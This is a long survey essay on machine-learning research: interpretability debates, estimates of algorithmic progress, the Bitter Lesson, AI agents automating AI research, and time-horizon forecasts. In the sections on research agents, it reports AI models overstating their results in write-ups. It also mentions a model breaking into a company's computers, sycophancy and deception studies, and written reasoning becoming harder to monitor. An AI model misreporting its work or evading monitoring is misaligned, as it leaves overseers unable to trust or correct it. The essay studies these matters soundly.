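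Some people object to this way of running a science. A commenter on the post argued that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its uses within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals is laborious, and that if its only test is whether it beats methods that skip this work, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Induction heads are a fair example for the critics, because their discoverers were studying toy transformers, and other people later used the discovery to design new layers.

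### Whether full understanding is possible

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that many years of effort had predictably produced little of practical use, because a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and nobody should expect to compress it into a description short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to things like honesty. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists the essay among its critiques of the field and estimates that 100 to 200 people work in the field full-time.

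Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression resembles Lillicrap and Kording's. It is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write out a whole language model as a readable program, but a weaker reason to stop looking for mechanisms. Smith and colleagues had already argued that a decent approximation might be enough to tell whether a model is faking good behaviour, and the induction head is useful although it accounts for a tiny part of what a model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott's method also reads and changes internal signals. They disagree with other interpretability researchers mainly about how much detail is worth having.

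The most optimistic reply came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, who helped start the field at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into too few neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

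Cammarata's original test case was InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. Neurons in language models often start with one job and branch out from it, he says. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

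He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started put the interpretable share in an older model at about 1.7 per cent by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figure depends on what counts as one job and how far into the weaker signals a researcher looks. His claim can be consistent with the superposition that Liu, Liu and Gore measured, since the directions that stand for tokens can overlap even if each neuron has a single job.

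Goodfire published fuller tests a month later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though using random text for comparison made the test easier. The researchers also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a rise of 0.058, more than twice the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

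inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, repeated the second test on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron is readable, a full account of how a model chose one word gets longer as models grow.

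Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, partly support Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and each time it added the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Their second part tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they usually detected harmful text less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had similarly found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders.

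*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the leading models work. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the big companies can check whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs, though some of them probably do. The companies are interested in this research, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

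### Anthropic's change of method

Anthropic's interpretability team had long had the ambitious aim of breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now also studies models at several levels of abstraction, depending on the question. For instance, after a model has broken into a real company's computers, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" and which details of the situation influenced it, and they may be able to find out without a complete list of the model's parts.

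This brings Anthropic closer to Nanda's position, though several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. One of these reasons also complicates the pragmatic advice to try simple methods first. Reading a model's written reasoning is among the simplest methods, and Lindsey expects it to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, developers will have more need for methods that read activations directly, because written reasoning will be a weaker alternative.

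## How much progress came from new ideas and how much from scale

Language models have improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because they learned to use it more efficiently. Researchers call this gain in efficiency algorithmic progress. They measure it by the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed loss, so a method that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, while the compute used to train a leading model doubles every six. Over ten years, better methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, and the compute used would grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Together, these changes would be equivalent to 35 doublings of compute, with 15 of them, or 43 per cent, coming from better methods.

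### An estimate from published models

These rates are close to those in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

L = A/(N e^(gt))^a + B/(D e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since the start, g is the rate at which methods improve the use of parameters, and h is the rate at which they improve the use of data. If h is 0.69, for example, a token has the same effect as two tokens a year earlier. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well they predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

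"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. It also estimates that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while the compute used grew a millionfold. Another calculation, which averages what each factor adds to the others, attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the progress to scale.

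The estimate is very uncertain. The first version of the paper gave a halving time of 5 to 14 months, and the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gave 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, ten years of better methods would be worth a factor of only 44. New methods and bigger models also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and Anson Ho's own 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

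### Testing the innovations directly

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Each replacement changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

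The gains also overlapped, so reversing one change at a time can exaggerate what each contributed. For four changes made since 2017, the factors measured separately multiply to 3.55, but reversing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads tokens in order and carries a memory from one to the next. As compute (C) increased, the avoidable part of the loss fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. Since 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39 to match a transformer trained with C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times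 for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss that a transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times as much at a lower loss.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Correcting the balance between model size and data, as the Chinchilla team did, multiplies that by 3.7. Smaller changes bring the total to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 3.7 uses the Chinchilla team's original constants, and the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give about 2.4, which makes little difference to the overall result.

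The figure of 352 is much less certain, because it comes from extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the total from 485 to 35,860. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might improve LSTMs. Their curves fit the data closely, but the law that Kaplan's team published in 2020 also fit closely and was mistaken.

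If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, nobody can divide the credit cleanly between ideas and compute, because the same invention is equivalent to about 8 times as much compute in a small experiment and hundreds of times as much in a large model. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use one modern design. The models' methods appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when it is an ordinary transformer.

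### Newer estimates, and the role of data

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better methods from those of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate them by training small models using different combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The latest drew on far more of the web, and its makers filtered it with a classifier trained to recognise useful text. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

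With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was worth 12.0 times as much compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times as much. Together they were worth about 15 times as much over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. That is much less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the two separate gains.

Patel and Han think work on methods mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by stopping gradients from exploding or memory from running out. The reduction in compute is a poor measure of a method's value if the run would have failed without it. Careful filtering of training text may also help small models more than large ones, which have more capacity to learn from messier text.

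In another 2026 analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is more doubtful about the gains from data quality. He studied a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. He estimates that, with data and model size held fixed, methods improved by about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026. He suspects that much of the apparent gain from better data came from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas people who later reproduced it generally trained on fresh text without repeating it. He puts the gain from data quality alone at 2 to 4 times over the period.

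Estimates based on the abilities or prices of finished models are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked how the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell among open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found a gain of about 3 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counted only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Anson Ho now guesses 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

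| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 |
| Gundlach | Training contest with fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models, methods and data | 1.57 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models | 3 |
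| Epoch AI | Informed guess, including post-training | 10 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach each level of ability | 60 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the first figure, the estimate from prices, and a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, all imply halving times of 6 to 8 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because falling loss and falling prices are different things. Some of the higher estimates may also undercount compute, because a small model can be trained on a large model's answers, and its total usually omits the compute used to train the large one.

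Controlled experiments support a gain of roughly 1.6 times a year for small-scale pretraining. The rate at the frontier could be several times higher, but nobody has measured it under controlled conditions.

### Where the large gains came from

The table below ranks the main changes. The figures come from Gundlach and colleagues, except where the table cites Patel and Han. The gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

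| Change | Gain | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 at 2023 compute | Trial and error |
| Better data | 12.0 (Patel and Han), or at most about 3 from earlier studies | Measurement |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 at 2023 compute | Measurement |
| Mixture of experts | At most about 2 | Trial and error |
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 | Trial and error |
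| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 | Partly theory |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | 1.44 | Partly theory |
| SwiGLU | 1.17 | Trial and error |

Some of these labels are open to argument. The transformer's designers had a good reason to replace LSTMs, which read tokens one after another and so make poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. But their reasoning was about hardware and didn't predict a better scaling exponent. Adam's inventors drew on an earlier optimizer derived from mathematical theory, and they published a proof that Adam would converge. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof, but practitioners kept using Adam successfully. Rotary encoding's designers worked out mathematically how to make attention depend on the distance between tokens, but their theory didn't explain learning.

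The table probably understates the value of the theory of training. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture before comparing them. µP saves developers much of that tuning on large models, so its benefit can't appear in a comparison of architectures that are already tuned.

A theory that predicted scaling exponents might have helped most with the transformer. A method that matches the effect of hundreds of times as much compute at large scale can seem to match only eight times as much in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues add that an even better method might look worse than the alternatives at small scale, so developers could discard it without learning how well it scales.

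### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a more general method that uses much more compute does better. For example, Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

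Sutton's explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as though they will always have the same amount. If developers' compute doubles every six months, building a rule of grammar into a program to cut the compute it needs by three quarters gains them only as much as waiting a year. If the rule also makes the program harder to scale, the program will soon perform worse than it would have without the rule.

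Sutton recommended building in "only the meta-methods", by which he meant general methods, such as search and learning, that can discover the world's complexity. A developer who follows this advice may not need a linguist, but still needs knowledge about learning, such as how the learning rate should change with width or how much text a model of a given size needs. The choice of general method also matters. LSTMs and transformers both learn language from examples without built-in grammar, yet they seem to differ greatly in how well they use the same compute.

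Specialised systems are also compatible with Sutton's argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that built-in knowledge of a subject is becoming less useful, but argues that specialising in a subject is still worthwhile. A program can specialise in chess by playing millions of games against itself, without anyone telling it how to play well.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) summarises the objection that Brooks and the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson raised: Sutton's own examples depended on a lot of human ingenuity. Image networks, for instance, use convolution because people noticed that a cat is still a cat when it moves across a picture. Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems kept. But if convolution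 counts as a general method, it is hard to say in advance what counts as built-in knowledge, which makes the lesson hard to refute.

The later success of transformers in vision gives Sutton's argument some support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that they build in fewer assumptions than convolutional networks and became more prominent as compute grew. Chemistry provides a more damaging counterexample. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way, and some networks have this symmetry built in. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which these networks kept their advantage over others as scale grew. Sutton had listed symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. His advice seems sound for rough human ideas about how a task works, but not for exact laws of physics. Language has few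 rules this exact, so the exception matters less for chatbots.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers treat the success of large language models as proof of the Bitter Lesson, but Sutton himself was less sure in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models use massive computation but also draw on a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as search overtook programs filled with chess knowledge.

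Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it by experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily a bad idea, but has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people become attached to relying on human knowledge. Patel pointed to language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training by experience. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a model can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning how the physical world behaves.

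The combination Patel described has so far worked better than Sutton's argument suggests, and nobody has built a system that matches the best language models without learning from human text. This doesn't refute Sutton, because he was predicting what would happen once developers ran short of such text. He also called the Bitter Lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

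In the same interview, Sutton gave human researchers more credit than readers of his essay might expect. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well. The evidence Wilson cites that networks can generalise without gradient descent fits this claim. When networks do generalise, Sutton thinks, it is because people kept trying different designs until one worked, and he wants algorithms to take over that search.

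In July 2026, Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* reported that Sutton had left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to work on a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder consider training on AI-written text "a big mistake", and he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

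## Whether AI systems can supply the missing explanations

Sutton wants algorithms to take over the search for designs that generalise. AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps, already do much of the engineering and run many of the experiments in this search at the companies that build them. There is much less evidence that they can explain why a method works or tell which explanations are worth pursuing.

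### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorts the work of OpenAI's agents into six categories devised by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

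High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. By itself, this is weak evidence that people still do the planning. A one-page plan may take thousands of lines of code to carry out, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI also says people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI's second report, in November, estimated how often agents complete a task without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the rates may have risen only because they learned which tasks suit an agent.

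Success also depended on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). Some engineering is still too hard for AI, so it isn't quite right to say that AI now does the engineering and people do the science.

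Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate.

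### Why companies report different speed-ups

Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding 19 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

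METR also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So a company can apparently improve its models almost twice as fast mainly because AI helps its researchers work faster, without making major discoveries by itself.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the guess of 80 per cent. METR also couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

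A rival explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. But Anthropic had released reasoning models well before October 2025, so they are a weaker explanation for an acceleration that began then.

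Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, Google DeepMind attributed the result to more compute and organisational investment.

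A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

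These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could contribute a lot to progress without making it faster, if other improvements have become harder to find. The article also links AI's help to more frequent releases, but a company that releases twice as many models, each half as big an improvement, is progressing at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent work than the October index covered.

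Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have progressed at different rates, but the choice of models also affects the estimate. When METR included models from all developers, its figure fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged trend with a single jump. The sustained acceleration appears in the unreleased models.

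Measures based on code tend to give the highest figures. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff produced, and METR (2026) published a calculation in July of what that might mean for research:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^β

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β was one half, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Thomas Kwa, who made the calculation, says that others at METR disagree with him.

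Research also needs compute, so a company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do. If the same formula gave compute and researchers equal weight, 2.8 would fall to about 1.7. Some of the extra code may also be for tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, a problem METR (2026) raised when discussing a survey in May. This helps explain how AI can write most of Google DeepMind's code without a visible effect on its index.

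### Tests of invention and judgement

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

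Kirgis and colleagues had tried a less structured test in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work, and the researchers who had done that work rejected both results. The agents did not fail for lack of engineering skill, since they did all the engineering. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach.

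AI did much better at repairing known faults. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, described AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people first had to decide what counted as sycophancy and find a way to measure it. A method can also reduce sycophancy without revealing why the model learned it.

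Judging research proposals seems to be harder for AI than carrying them out. In TASTE, a test also published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would score as high as that model about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so greater general ability did not improve agreement with the experts.

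TASTE treats the experts' choices as correct, but experts can be wrong, as they often were when Wen, Si and colleagues asked them to predict which research ideas would work. The models in TASTE may therefore have different taste from the experts, not worse. Wen, Si and colleagues could check the predictions against results, but many safety proposals have no results yet, and some are about systems that nobody has built.

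These tests mostly support the idea that AI does well when a computer can score its results and badly when someone has to judge whether a question or an answer is any good. Epoch AI's test is an exception, because the models could run experiments to measure how much a new method helped and still fell far short. An agent can use a score to check whether an idea worked, but it still has to think of the idea, and it can do only a limited number of training runs. This weakness may not last, since OpenAI's researchers already credit Codex with some of the ideas behind a newer model.

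### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has had its greatest research successes in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Sophie Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*

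A checked proof can also give people an explanation. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who made the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

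Proofs that a proof checker has not verified still need careful reading. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others.

AI will probably speed up the parts of deep learning theory that are mathematics. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. The proof checker Lean could have verified every step of µP's derivation without revealing that the derivation's assumption of extremely wide networks fails in most large training runs. Kosson and colleagues found this by measuring real networks.

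Some explanations make predictions that a computer can score. Simon and colleagues say a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws is whether it can predict the exponents from first principles. An AI agent could propose many theories, calculate the exponents that each predicts for a new collection of text, and train models to see which is right. It could also design experiments to test an accepted explanation, as Santurkar and colleagues did for batch normalisation.

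Answers to other open questions, such as how to define a feature mathematically, are harder to score. An agent could propose many precise definitions, but someone would still have to judge which captured what interpretability researchers need.

### Leaving the theory to AI

Simon and colleagues give three replies to the objection that human theorists may be wasting their time because AI is getting so good at research that it will understand itself before people do.

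Simon and colleagues say that theory is already useful and will become more so, which makes the work worth doing whatever AI achieves later. µP is already useful, but it is still the theory's clearest practical success. They expect their main open problems to take up to a decade to solve. If AI can solve them much sooner, their argument justifies only the work that becomes useful before then.

They also think AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and in isolation, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI, at least during a transitional period. The evidence from OpenAI and METR fits this so far, because people still choose most of the questions. A recent algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight, fits it less well. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who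 verified, simplified and clarified the result, wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

Their last reply is about safety. Unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, humans will have to oversee them, and a theory that humans can follow would help. This is their strongest reply, because it would still hold if AI became far better than people at finding theories. But it is a reason for people to understand the theory, which they can do without discovering it, as experts did with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. People would also need to test the theory with their own experiments, because the models in Epoch AI's study overstated their results.

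## How each view leads to a forecast of timelines

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027. A year earlier, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. These forecasts concern different milestones and rest on different kinds of evidence. People who hold the engineering view expect trends in compute and ability to continue, so they extrapolate from them. People who hold the empirical-science view first want to know what drives those trends, because the trends may change when their causes do. People who hold the philosophical view think the date depends on when somebody has a missing idea, which can't be predicted from trends in compute.

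### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The best-known graph comes from METR, the independent evaluator. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. The 170 tasks included picking out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds, and speeding up a trading program with custom GPU code, which takes 8 hours. For each model they fitted a curve:

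probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 8-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

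The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a month of work, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They thought most of the uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, neither of which their margin of error included.

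The trend has since become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought her guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

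METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. From 40 hours in November 2026, about two more doublings would bring that length to a month of work in mid-2027. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a month in early 2028.

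The latest time horizons are rough. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in that set. Most human times in the new set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis. At the current rate, an error of that size in the horizon would shift a forecast by only about four months.

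Whether the horizon carries over to real work matters more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that the horizons at 80 per cent success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stayed at 40-fold, the horizon on real work would lag the tests by about 19 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

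Reliability may be the main obstacle. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours gives a 50 per cent horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. This is a crude fit to two points for each month, and if some of the tasks were impossible, the success rate could not get near 100 per cent however much the agents improved. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of employees.

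### What drives the trend

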